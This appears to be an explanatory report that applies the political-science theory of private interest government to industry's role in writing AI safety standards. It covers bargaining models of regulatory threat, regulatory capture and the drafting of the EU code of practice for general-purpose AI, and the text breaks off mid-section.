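# Private interest government: how industry helps write AI safety standards

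## What private interest government means

In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body to set safety standards for AI. They were basing it on the American regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Political scientists have used the term "private interest government" since the 1980s for arrangements in which an industry association makes or applies binding rules for its members, with authority that the state grants or backs. The association may be a chamber of commerce, a professional body or a federation of manufacturers. Unlike an ordinary lobby, which asks the state for rules, such an association makes the rules itself.

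The term comes from Wolfgang Streeck, a German sociologist, and Philippe Schmitter, an American political scientist, who studied business associations together in the early 1980s. They set out the theory in the article *Community, market, state – and associations?* (1985), which is also the opening chapter of a book they edited, *Private interest government* (1985). Its studies cover ten Western industrial countries and subjects from advertising and accountancy to dairy farming.

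Other writers had already used "private government" to describe very different things, including large corporations, universities and the Irish Republican Army's settling of disputes outside the courts, often hinting at illegitimate influence. Streeck and Schmitter added "interest" to narrow the term to self-government by a group with a common self-interest. It applies only where someone tries to use the group's collective action for public policy.

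### A fourth way of ordering society

Social theorists usually attribute social order to community, market or state. Streeck and Schmitter argued that advanced industrial societies have a fourth source of order, the association, which has its own logic. They compared the four on twelve attributes, but their argument depends mostly on five.

| | Community | Market | State | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
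| What coordinates people | Spontaneous solidarity | Dispersed competition | Hierarchical control | Negotiation within and between organisations |
| Main actors | Families | Firms | Bureaucratic agencies | Associations that represent a class, sector or profession |
| Means of exchange | Esteem | Money | Coercion | Recognition of each other's status, and the compliance of members |
| Why ordinary participants go along | Belonging | Material benefit | Fear of punishment | Less uncertainty and a proportionate share |
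| How decisions come about | General agreement | Consumer preference | Authoritative ruling | Equal representation, gradual adjustment, joint ratification |

Most scholars had treated associations as a source of disorder. Economists saw them as cartels, and political scientists and lawyers saw them as a threat to parliament. Streeck and Schmitter thought these views were one-sided rather than wrong. Markets also wear down communities, and states distort markets, yet nobody concludes that markets and states contribute nothing to order.

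A single firm in a competitive market cannot foresee how its choice will change the overall result, but large organised groups can, because each can help or harm the others in predictable ways. This gives them a reason to seek lasting agreements, or pacts. The obstacle is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. Suppose that every manufacturer in a sector would profit from the sector's reputation for safe products, but each can save money by skipping a test that its rivals pay for. An association can promise the government that its members will run the test, but the promise is worth little unless the association can discipline members who break it. Voluntary groups seldom have that power. Private interest government gives associations this power, but the resulting compromises are slow and nobody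 finds them fully satisfactory.

### How an association acquires public status

In *Theories and practices of neocorporatism*, Streeck and Kenworthy (2005) compare two settlements that democracies have made with organised interests. In the United States, and to varying degrees in other English-speaking countries, groups won the right to lobby the elected legislature on condition that they stayed strictly separate from state authority. Membership had to be voluntary, and groups were preferably small, specialised and competing, so that none could take over the state. Political scientists call this pluralism. Continental European states conceded semipublic authority to farmers, employers, unions, churches and the liberal professions. These groups could make binding decisions for their members, and in exchange they coordinated their main activities with the government. Membership was often obligatory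 in practice even where the law did not require it. From the 1970s this second settlement was called neocorporatism. Private interest government is the form it takes when the state hands a public task to a particular group.

A lobby typically begins to move from one role to the other when officials and its industry disagree over whether, and on what terms, the state should intervene in the conduct of firms. If the state is strong enough to impose direct control, the industry gains a new interest in preventing it, which can be so pressing that the industry will give up some of its other interests. Officials may accept collective self-regulation, even though they lose direct control and have to make concessions, because they expect it to cost less and work better in practice. The two sides then bargain over both substance and procedure.

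In the end, the association gains public status, by which Streeck and Schmitter mean a share in the state's privilege of making and enforcing binding decisions. This goes well beyond a right to comment on drafts. Officials recognize the association as the sector's spokesman and guarantee it access. Membership and dues are compulsory or nearly so, which stops firms from resigning to escape a rule. The state also delegates powers to the association, giving it jurisdiction over its members' conduct and responsibility for some public policy tasks. Associations want public status because voluntary support provides only limited money, stability and authority.

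The state's help is obvious in Austria, which requires businesses to belong to chambers. Elsewhere it is easier to miss. Streeck and Schmitter mention a standards body whose membership is ostensibly voluntary. Courts use its standards when they decide liability claims, so a manufacturer that ignores them runs a legal risk, even though the body has no formal tie to the courts. At a minimum, the state has to tolerate an association's power over its members. Private interest government cannot start where the law strictly protects the right to stay outside associations and to obey nobody except the state.

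### When self-interest yields a public good

The theory explains why an industry's rules might benefit people outside the industry by distinguishing goods for a group from goods for society. An association pursues things that benefit its whole category of members, such as public trust in auditors. Private interest government becomes possible where such a good partly overlaps with the common good. Streeck and Schmitter believed that this happens more often than people suppose, and they could cite the economist Mancur Olson, a severe critic of interest groups, as conceding that it happens sometimes. How far the two goods overlap depends, within limits, on how the group is organised and on its bargain with the state.

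Breadth of membership matters because an association that speaks for one narrow product can push the costs of its demands onto everyone else, while one that also includes suppliers and rival producers has to settle many of those conflicts internally. Officials can seek a similar effect by making a full range of narrow associations negotiate with each other. Either way, Streeck and Schmitter require the negotiating parties to have roughly equal organisational strength and each to have a monopoly of representation, since a firm that dislikes a rule could otherwise move to a more lenient association. They also expect members to share some common identity and at least a rudimentary commitment to people outside the group, such as respect for a code of conduct. If members are committed only to their own group, Streeck and Schmitter doubt that the arrangement can be stable or reliable.

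Above all, the state must remain able to regulate directly, so that industry faces the prospect of stricter public rules if its own are missing or weak. Political scientists call this regulatory threat the shadow of hierarchy. It gives the industry a reason to negotiate, and afterwards it keeps the association attentive to outsiders. The theory therefore calls for a state strong enough to design, monitor and replace a self-regulating system. If officials lose the expertise or legal power to write the rules themselves, the association has little reason to concede anything.

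Later research found the same pattern beyond national borders. Ronit (2001), in *Institutions of Private Authority in Global Governance*, describes private organisations that design self-regulation with existing or expected public regulation in mind. Ronit also cites early work on shipping, an industry that came under pressure to set basic rules of competition partly to avoid state intervention.

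### Streit's objection

The economist Manfred Streit rejected the whole idea in *The Mirage of Neo-Corporatism* (1988). He argued that politicians violate basic principles of democratic legitimacy and control when they bring large organised interests into negotiations and make them partly or wholly responsible for carrying out the results. Voters can remove a government but not the officers of a trade association. Streit also saw no solid theory behind the hope that such bargains would make welfare states easier to govern or improve their economies. He saw in neocorporatism a "pretense of knowledge", Friedrich Hayek's phrase for the assumption that planners know what only dispersed market participants can know.

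Streeck and Schmitter had conceded part of this three years earlier. They wrote that associations usually deliberate informally and in secret, to keep out both external pressure and dissenting members, and that they weigh influence by arbitrary standards and obscure procedures. They judged the resulting deficit of legitimacy to be fairly serious. But under their conditions, the state monitors an association and can credibly step in, which keeps the association at least partly accountable to the public. They also recommended the model only for selected sectors and issues, and called the idea of a comprehensive associational system misleading.

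The reply addresses control better than legitimacy. A government that can take back a delegated power has not given up control of it. But people who are affected by a rule and had no say when the association wrote it benefit only if officials examine the rule seriously before letting it stand. Jessop notes in his introduction that the article does not explain how particular interests and the public interest can be reconciled, and that it pays little attention to political parties and social movements.

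The theory also partly addresses the problem of knowledge. An association's staff know more about the firms' circumstances than a ministry does, which helps when they write rules. But the same gap makes the ministry a weaker monitor. The gap is wide in AI. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, puts industry's share of the most notable models of 2024 at nearly 90 percent, up from 60 percent a year earlier.

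Change over time is another difficulty. Streeck and Kenworthy recall Max Weber's argument that a state built on fixed occupational groups presupposes a static society, because a dynamic one keeps creating new groups and dissolving old ones. They add that rule by organised producers would resist adjustment to new demand and would be acceptable only if technology were stable. Weber was writing about an entire political order, so his argument does not refute self-government in a single sector, but a milder version still applies. An association represents the firms that exist when it writes its rules, and an entrant with a different method may find that the rules fit it badly. The European examples also proved less durable than the theory's readers might have hoped. *From National Corporatism to Transnational Pluralism*, a later paper by Schmitter and Streeck, analyses the decline of national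 neocorporatism in the years after the second oil shock, when they were also working out the concept.

### From consultation to self-regulation

The phrase "private interest government" does not seem to have entered the literature on AI, and applying it to AI companies is this report's interpretation. Writers on AI use related terms. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, uses "private governance" in Hyperdimensional's *On private governance* for standards, best practices and other mechanisms that arise outside government but under its oversight. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who opt in. Certified developers would be protected from damages claims in tort when customers misuse their models. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that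 governments require companies to buy regulatory services from licensed private regulators, as a remedy for "excessive delegation to industry". The private regulators in both schemes need not be associations of the companies they regulate, so neither scheme is private interest government in the strict sense. Ball's scheme comes close to the bargain of 1985, however, because developers would receive legal protection in exchange for submitting to private rules.

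The kind of text also matters. A regulation is a rule that a public body makes under a statute and can enforce with penalties. A standard specifies how to make, do or measure something, and is voluntary until a law, a contract or a court attaches consequences to it. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue that because practical constraints put ideal governance out of reach, standards developed through open processes with many kinds of participants are the most promising "second-best" approach to AI. A code sets out how a group should behave, or how its members can show that they meet a broader law. For example, the European Union's 2025 code of practice describes how providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act.

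Industry can be involved in any of these texts to different degrees. At the lowest level, officials consult companies but write the text themselves, as when an American agency publishes a draft regulation and invites comments. Companies may change a great deal this way or nothing at all. The NYU Center on International Cooperation wants private-sector engagement in AI governance to become more than a "tick-the-box" exercise.

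In co-drafting, the next level up, industry representatives write or negotiate the text together with the public body that will adopt, approve or rely on it. In a modest example from December 2026, American officials and six companies that had signed the Trump administration's AI accord met and set dates for carrying it out, including the end of that month for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The commitments are soft. For example, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies "will aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance.

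Further up the scale, industry writes the whole draft and a public body decides whether it takes effect. This is usually done through a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which OpenAI and its partners took as their model, is an SRO for American brokers. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* points out that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Co-drafting and supervised drafting are both forms of co-regulation, in which a public body sets the aims and keeps the power to approve or enforce, while industry supplies much of the detail.

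In self-regulation, an industry writes rules and applies them to itself without any public body's approval. The planned AI standards body fits this description for now. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight. They then pressed ahead without it, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body would resemble FINRA, but without FINRA's government supervisor. It would become private interest government only if the state gave it authority, for instance by requiring membership or letting courts rely on its standards. Fathom, a nonprofit that advocates private governance under public oversight, objects that in pure self-regulation the regulator and the regulated are the same party, and little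 besides reputation enforces the rules.

### Influence and capture

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have the most at stake in these texts. Laws and proposals define them by computing power, revenue or tested capability. Their influence on a rule is easy to observe but proves little by itself. For example, a developer can improve a rule by showing a committee that a proposed test cannot detect the fault it is meant to detect.

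Regulatory capture is influence that moves a rule or its enforcement away from the public interest and towards the industry's. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about what capture could look like in American AI policy, and they defined capture by outcomes that harm the public. In the conference version, they call industry participation an important part of the policy process and reserve the word "capture" for cases in which industry co-opts regulation to put private welfare above public welfare. The developer in the last paragraph would be engaged in capture if the test worked, the public needed it, and the committee dropped it to spare the company a delay.

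Applying this definition means deciding what the public interest required, and people disagree about that. Streeck and Schmitter's 1985 theory offers a sign that is easier to check, which is whether the state can still threaten to intervene directly. In their account, pressure politics that ends in the capture of an agency removes that threat or makes it ineffective, and the survival of the threat is what most clearly separates private interest government from capture. The test is whether officials still have the legal power, staff and political support to write the rule themselves. It applies on every rung of the ladder, including the lowest, because companies that never draft a line can still lobby until no agency is able to regulate them.

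## Why governments share the drafting with industry

Even when a government could write a safety rule alone, it often has reasons to involve industry. The agency may lack the knowledge and staff to draft the rule, and companies tend to resist a rule less if they helped write it. In return, companies gain some say over requirements that a legislature might otherwise impose on them.

### What officials gain

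Governments share the drafting mainly because officials lack technical knowledge. Héritier and Eckert (2008) write in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* that political actors increasingly rely on private ones in technically complex areas because private actors have greater expertise. Suppose an agency wants developers to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. To write a usable rule, its staff need to know which tests exist, how much the results change when the tester rewords a question, and how long a test takes. The developers' engineers know much of this because they run such tests. An agency that guesses may end up requiring an expensive test that detects little. Reiss (2012), in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, argues that industry can help regulators minimize such unintended consequences. Reiss also insists that when a close relationship between industry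 and regulator serves the public, and when it harms the public, is an empirical question.

Companies bring other resources besides expertise. Knill and Lehmkuhl (2002), in *Private Actors and the State*, also list money, personnel and technology, and point to cases where private organisations were better equipped than bureaucracies to solve complex technological problems. When an industry sends engineers to a drafting committee, it pays their salaries, which saves money for an agency with few specialists, but the engineers still work for their companies while they draft.

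Officials may also want a deal because legislation is slow and can fail. The magazine *Resources* (2007) attributes voluntary environmental programmes partly to frustration with long and expensive battles over new regulations. Most of the programmes covered pollutants that the government had not yet regulated and might have struggled to get legal authority over. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) presents a less favourable model, in which programmes that offer companies modest technical help and good publicity may be weak tools that officials use when political opposition has made an environmental tax impossible. Both accounts could be true of the same programme, and a weak agreement may still be worth having if the realistic alternative was nothing.

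Carvão, Atir and Ancheva (2025), in *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI*, drew on 49 interviews with industry leaders, policymakers and congressional staff, and concluded that the US Congress still lacked the political will and urgency to act on AI. A slow legislature makes a deal with industry more attractive to officials, but it also makes it harder for them to threaten industry with legislation.

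Finally, officials hope firms will comply willingly. Delmas and Terlaak write in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* that such agreements let regulators protect the environment with less cost and confrontation than "command-and-control" regulation, in which the state prescribes what firms must do. A company that has agreed to a test has less reason to fight it in court, and its engineers have probably worked out how to run it.

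### What companies gain

Companies want workable rules, which often means rules that let them choose the method. A law might prescribe a procedure, while an agreement would set only the result. Delmas and Terlaak add that firms use agreements to develop new environmental skills before their competitors do and to advertise their good behaviour to customers. For AI, the head start could matter a lot. If a large developer helps write a standard around tests it already runs, it has little to change, while a new entrant has to build the same tests from scratch.

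Companies also want legal certainty. The technology executives Carvão and colleagues interviewed asked for regulatory clarity but warned against rigid rules that treat every use of AI alike. Differing state laws make compliance harder for companies that operate across the United States. With a common standard, a developer knows before release what others will expect of it, and its lawyers have something to cite if a customer sues afterwards.

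A common minimum standard protects careful companies from free riders, rivals that benefit from the industry's good reputation without helping to maintain it. Whether companies can provide such a standard by themselves depends on the problem they face. When everyone wants the same solution, they face what Knill and Lehmkuhl call a coordination problem, which is comparatively easy to solve. In an agreement problem, everyone wants a common solution but they disagree about which one. For example, manufacturers may need compatible products, but each wants the others to adopt its design. Bargaining can usually settle this. A defection problem is harder because it is a prisoner's dilemma.

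Safety testing is largely a defection problem, since a developer that skips a test can release its model sooner. A careful developer may therefore have more reason than a careless one to want a rule that binds everyone. Carvão and colleagues interviewed industry figures, some of whom admitted privately that voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harmful uses of AI.

Companies also help draft standards to head off stricter regulation, and sometimes they admit it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998 working paper; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) gives several examples. In 1995 six of Wall Street's largest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on the sale of privately traded derivatives to try to avoid legal restrictions. The technical director of the American association of home appliance makers said that "the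 only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government".

### Why the threat holds the bargain together

Without the prospect of a law, industry would still want clarity and a good reputation, but it would have much less reason to accept costly requirements. Héritier and Eckert tested this on European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made industry willing to regulate itself. Once industry had pre-empted the law, companies carried out their commitments under only a weak threat of government intervention. The two sectors they studied performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to different market incentives.

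This finding suggests that a single burst of political pressure may not be enough. The threat is strongest before the companies sign, but the public needs it most in the years afterwards, when keeping the promise costs money and legislators have turned to other issues. Customers who care about the result may then hold the companies to their promise, but they are a poor substitute for officials when much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product.

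A state can maintain its threat by granting authority for a limited time. Knill and Lehmkuhl describe how the United States did this with ICANN, the private non-profit organisation that took over administering internet domain names in 1998. ICANN could write and apply its own rules, including a procedure for settling disputes over names. But its authority depended on contracts with the Department of Commerce that had to be renewed every year, and in ICANN's early years the government also kept final authority over some of the main servers.

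Even a credible threat to legislate sometimes fails. Meyer found that the European Commission's threat did not have the predicted effect in intermodal transport, in which freight moves between different kinds of vehicle. Those involved thought the threat very credible, and European institutions had comparatively high control over the private process. One case does not refute the theory, but it suggests that credibility and control are not enough. The industry must also be able to make a deal and hold its members to it.

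### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much the threat of legislation is worth. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require AI developers to reach safety level 10 on an agreed scale, at a total cost of 120. Reaching any level *s* voluntarily would cost *s* squared, so level 10 would cost 100. The law would add 20 for paperwork and for methods that industry would not have chosen. The regulator cares only about the expected level of safety, and industry cares only about its expected cost.

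Suppose the law would pass with probability 0.5 if talks failed. Industry would then expect to pay half of 120, or 60, so it will accept any voluntary level that costs no more than that, up to about 7.7, the square root of 60. Without a deal, the regulator expects half of level 10, or 5, so it will refuse anything lower. Any level between 5 and 7.7 leaves both sides at least as well off as without a deal.

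| Probability that the law passes | Industry's expected cost without a deal | Lowest level the regulator accepts | Highest level industry accepts | Level if both bargain equally well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| 0.9 | 108 | 9 | 10.4 | 9.7 |

In every row, government and industry could both gain from a deal, partly because voluntary safety is cheaper and partly because each further level of safety costs more than the one before. Guaranteeing level 5 voluntarily costs industry 25, while a 0.5 probability of the law gives the same expected safety but costs industry 60 on average. At a probability of 0.9, industry would accept slightly more safety than the law requires, because a deal would save it the extra cost of complying with the law.

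The level the two sides agree on within the range depends on who bargains better. With a probability of 0.5, officials who could make a final offer would ask for 7.7, leaving industry with almost no saving. If industry could make the final offer, it would propose 5 and save 35, and the public would get no more safety than it could expect from waiting for the law. The last column assumes the Nash solution, which is standard in bargaining theory and in which the two sides settle on the level that maximises the product of their gains.

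An agency that relies on companies for its cost estimates starts at a disadvantage. If they persuade it that level 6 costs 60, when it really costs 36, the agency will think it has won all it can and stop bargaining. But bargaining skill matters less here than how likely the threat is. The best deal officials can get when the threat has a probability of 0.1 is worse than the worst deal at 0.5, and the best deal at 0.5 is worse than the worst at 0.9.

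The example follows *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), in which the economists Segerson and Miceli modelled pollution agreements. They showed that with a single firm there is always an agreement that benefits both sides. A higher probability of legislation generally raises the level of protection in the agreement. If the probability is high enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society, though this is not guaranteed. Segerson and Miceli continued this research in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

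The example assumes that the regulator values a certain level 5 as much as an even chance of level 10, which is doubtful when the subject is safety. If a safeguard does nothing until it reaches level 8, the assumption is wrong. In that case, no level that industry would accept at a probability of 0.5 would protect anybody, and officials should pursue the law despite the risk of failure.

### Broken promises and lobbying

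The example also assumes that industry keeps its word. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, points out that almost all voluntary environmental agreements lack legal force. If a company breaks one, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, after a delay. The company therefore compares the cost of keeping its promise now with the discounted cost of a law later.

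Suppose in the example that a broken promise still leads to an even chance of a law, but only some years later, and that the company gives costs at that date half the weight of costs today. It will then keep promises that cost up to 30 rather than 60, and the highest level it will deliver falls from 7.7 to about 5.5. It may sign up to more than that. In Glachant's model, the company is willing to sign any agreement, because signing postpones the law even if the company doesn't intend to comply. A regulator therefore learns little from the company's willingness to sign.

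Industry can also lobby to lower the probability. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.1 would lower industry's expected cost without a deal from 60 to 12, so companies would gain from spending up to 48 on lobbying. The highest level they would accept in a deal would fall from 7.7 to 3.5. The probability can also drop for other reasons, such as when a White House order on AI stalls.

Lobbying can also strengthen a voluntary deal, because it costs money. In Glachant's model, a company that fights a bill pays for the lobbying and then for complying with whatever law passes. To avoid the lobbying expense, it will accept a voluntary standard somewhat stricter than the weakened law. If the agreement were perfectly enforceable, some deal would therefore always improve on legislation, though it would still fall short of what would be best for society. Without enforcement, this is no longer guaranteed. A legislature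 open to lobbying passes weak laws, which makes a voluntary deal look better by comparison but also weakens the punishment for breaking it. In the simplest version of the model, agreements improve most on legislation when the legislature is moderately open to lobbying.

Real industries also have more than one company, and each would like the others to do the work of avoiding legislation. Segerson and Miceli found that such free-riding can make an agreement less likely, but it need not prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faced an emissions tax if it missed a collective target, and found that a group of firms would still have reason to join even if others stayed out. In Manzini (2000), *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, the firm with the most aggressive attitude to environmental control essentially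 determines what the whole industry agrees to. If that pattern held for AI, one stubborn developer could keep a standard weaker than its rivals were ready to accept.

### When industry moves first

Companies can act before a government invites them to negotiate. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled an industry that cuts its pollution before anyone has proposed a law. The firms first choose how much to cut. Consumers see this and decide whether to organise a campaign for regulation, which takes time and money. If they do, firms and consumers both lobby, and the government sets a rule.

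The firms can prevent a consumer campaign by voluntarily providing less safety than it would win, because campaigning has a cost. Suppose a campaign would raise safety to level 5 but would cost consumers as much as two levels are worth to them. They will then not campaign if the firms provide level 3. If consumers do campaign, early action by the firms means that consumers have less left to ask for and that further safety costs the firms more. Maxwell and colleagues say that voluntary action makes consumers "soft" and firms "tough".

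How much the firms do to regulate themselves depends on how hard it is to organise a campaign. If it is nearly impossible, the firms can avoid a campaign without doing anything. As organising gets easier, they have to offer more. If it becomes very easy, preventing a campaign may not be worth what they would have to offer, and they may abandon self-regulation and fight the campaign instead.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the main prediction with American data on 17 toxic chemicals that manufacturers could release without legal limit at the time. From 1987 a federal law required manufacturers to report their releases, and the government published the figures. Total releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40 percent by 1992. The economists measured the threat of regulation in each state by membership per person in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council.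 They allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. States with higher estimated membership had lower releases per dollar of manufacturing output.

The result supports the theory but does not prove it. Membership was also higher in states with more graduates and fewer Republican voters, and firms there may have faced more pressure from customers and employees as well as from legislators. The data begin in 1987, so nobody can compare releases before and after the reporting law. Still, pollution fell fastest where the state was dirtiest to begin with and where more people belonged to groups that could organise a campaign.

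Maxwell and colleagues concluded that self-regulation that heads off a law leaves both firms and consumers better off than a political fight would have, provided that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. They therefore favour letting competitors coordinate their voluntary limits, which antitrust law might otherwise discourage. But they are comparing self-regulation with a fight that consumers tend to do badly in. There are many consumers and each hopes that others will campaign, so in the model even a law that they win is weaker than would be best for society. Self-regulation may protect them even less.

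### A seat for the public

The bargain described so far is between government and industry, with the public only applying pressure from outside. In the early 1990s, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Tripartism* that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate, such as repeated dealings and room for discretion, often encourage capture and corruption too. The usual remedies are to limit officials' discretion, rotate them between posts and give each agency several industries to oversee, but these also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed empowering public interest groups as a third party, so that officials could work closely with industry while those groups watched the relationship.

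To have a full seat in a negotiation over AI testing, a consumer or safety group would need to see the same test results as the agency, be able to object before the other two parties had settled rather than only comment on a finished draft, and have some way to act if the agency later failed to enforce the rule. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that some forms of capture are desirable, but they used the word more broadly than Wei and colleagues, who reserve it for influence that harms the public.

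Maxwell and colleagues warn, based on their model, that when governments subsidise consumers' participation in regulation, they may make organising so easy that firms give up on self-regulation. Both sides then pay for a political fight they could have avoided. The warning applies less directly to tripartism, because a group with a seat can bargain for a better voluntary rule, whereas the consumers in the model can only campaign or do nothing.

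A more basic objection is that the third party can be captured too. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that they underestimate the subtle and varied influence of interest groups, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. A public interest group needs money and experts, and in a field like AI both may come from the companies it negotiates with. It may also represent its own donors or members better than it represents the public. If officials or companies choose the group, they have a strong incentive to prefer one that will not delay the drafting.

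Officials could reduce this risk by giving seats to several groups, publishing who funds them and letting rivals compete to replace them. Carvão and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which government, industry and civil society write evaluation standards together. To guard against capture, they would spread oversight across agencies, civil society organisations and independent auditors, and rotate the leadership so that no single company dominates. Rotation would protect smaller developers from larger ones, but it would do little for the public if the chair only passed from one developer to another.

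## How model developers helped write the European code of practice

When the European Union organised the drafting of its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2024 and 2025, it invited publishers, academics, small firms and campaign groups to comment on every draft. The companies that would have to follow the code could also comment, and they had their own meetings with the drafters. Much of the argument about the code concerns those meetings and whether they weakened the text.

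### What the law left open

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on "providers", the companies that develop a model and put it on the European market. Article 53 covers all providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these providers must document certain information for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for the few models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as a chemical attack or loss of human control. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

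The Act leaves most of the detail open. For example, a provider must evaluate a model for systemic risk, but the Act does not list the tests. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Act relies heavily on harmonised standards to fill such gaps. These standards take years to write, so Article 56 requires the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The first was due by 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August, when providers' duties began to apply, the Commission could write common rules itself.

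The AI Act had already passed, whereas companies in Segerson and Miceli's model negotiate over a law that may never pass. A company that rejected the code would still have to obey the Act, so the companies were bargaining over what the law would mean in practice. The regulatory threat was that the Commission could write the rules itself, but the companies could threaten not to sign. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a civil society participant who said that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters would want to concede enough to get them.

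### Who held the pen

The AI Office (2024) invited providers and other interested parties to take part, and planned for the process to last nine months. It also appointed the drafters, choosing thirteen chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the selection criteria as expertise, experience, independence, and a balance of gender and geography. One chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned for years about the dangers of advanced AI.

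The chairs led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should govern it. According to the European Commission's call for participants, the chairs' role was to combine the contributions from the consultation and the participants. The companies therefore did not write the clauses or vote on them, which puts the code somewhere between consultation and full co-drafting.

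Participation was broad. The AI Office received almost 430 submissions to its opening consultation, according to the European Commission's *Meet the Chairs leading the development of the first General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). Nearly 1,000 people attended the online launch on 30 September 2024, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 organisations.

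Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. By headcount it was right.

### Separate workshops for providers

The European Commission announced from the start that providers, as the code's "main addressees", would get dedicated workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The workshops followed Chatham House rules, under which attendees may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. In its notice of the first workshop, the Commission promised to share high-level minutes with the plenary, the full body of participants in the drafting.

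Such meetings give the drafters access to the companies' technical knowledge. They may also let an engineer explain a test's weakness more frankly, because rivals and journalists cannot quote the explanation. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which the Commission included civil society, though the Act did not require it, and gave the providers direct access.

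In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, published an investigation based on lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. Fifteen American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those reportedly invited to the provider workshops. The remaining 350 or so organisations could not attend these workshops, and sources said the AI Office never sent them the promised minutes.

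The same sources described working group meetings that left little room for discussion. Participants had to submit questions in advance through an online tool where others could vote for them, and the AI Office would normally consider the ten most popular. During the meetings, they could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Sometimes they had to apply to speak about a document before they had seen it. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up later to find possible allies. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

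In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in response that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This may be true of written comments, which everyone in the plenary could send, but it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own call for participants, which offered one group a channel the others did not have. The unequal access is well documented, mostly by the Commission itself, but it is harder to tell whether it changed the code.

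The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups had prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Wavestone, the French firm that led the consortium, had agreed in 2023 to help Microsoft bring its AI assistant Copilot to French companies, and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which owns the second consortium member, the Italian consultancy Intellera, sells generative AI services. The third, the Brussels think tank CEPS, had paying corporate members that included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

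Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem. Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can affect which ones the chairs notice, but has much less influence than someone who writes the code.

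### What changed between the drafts

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. The chairs based it on the consultation and one provider workshop, according to the European Commission. The second draft followed in December, and the Commission scheduled working group meetings on it for the week of 13 January 2025 and workshops with providers and member states for the last two weeks of that month. The chairs presented the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March, nearly a month late, and gave participants until 30 March to comment.

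The third draft was softer than the second in several places where the companies had objected. Corporate Europe Observatory compared the drafts with confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had given member-state governments.

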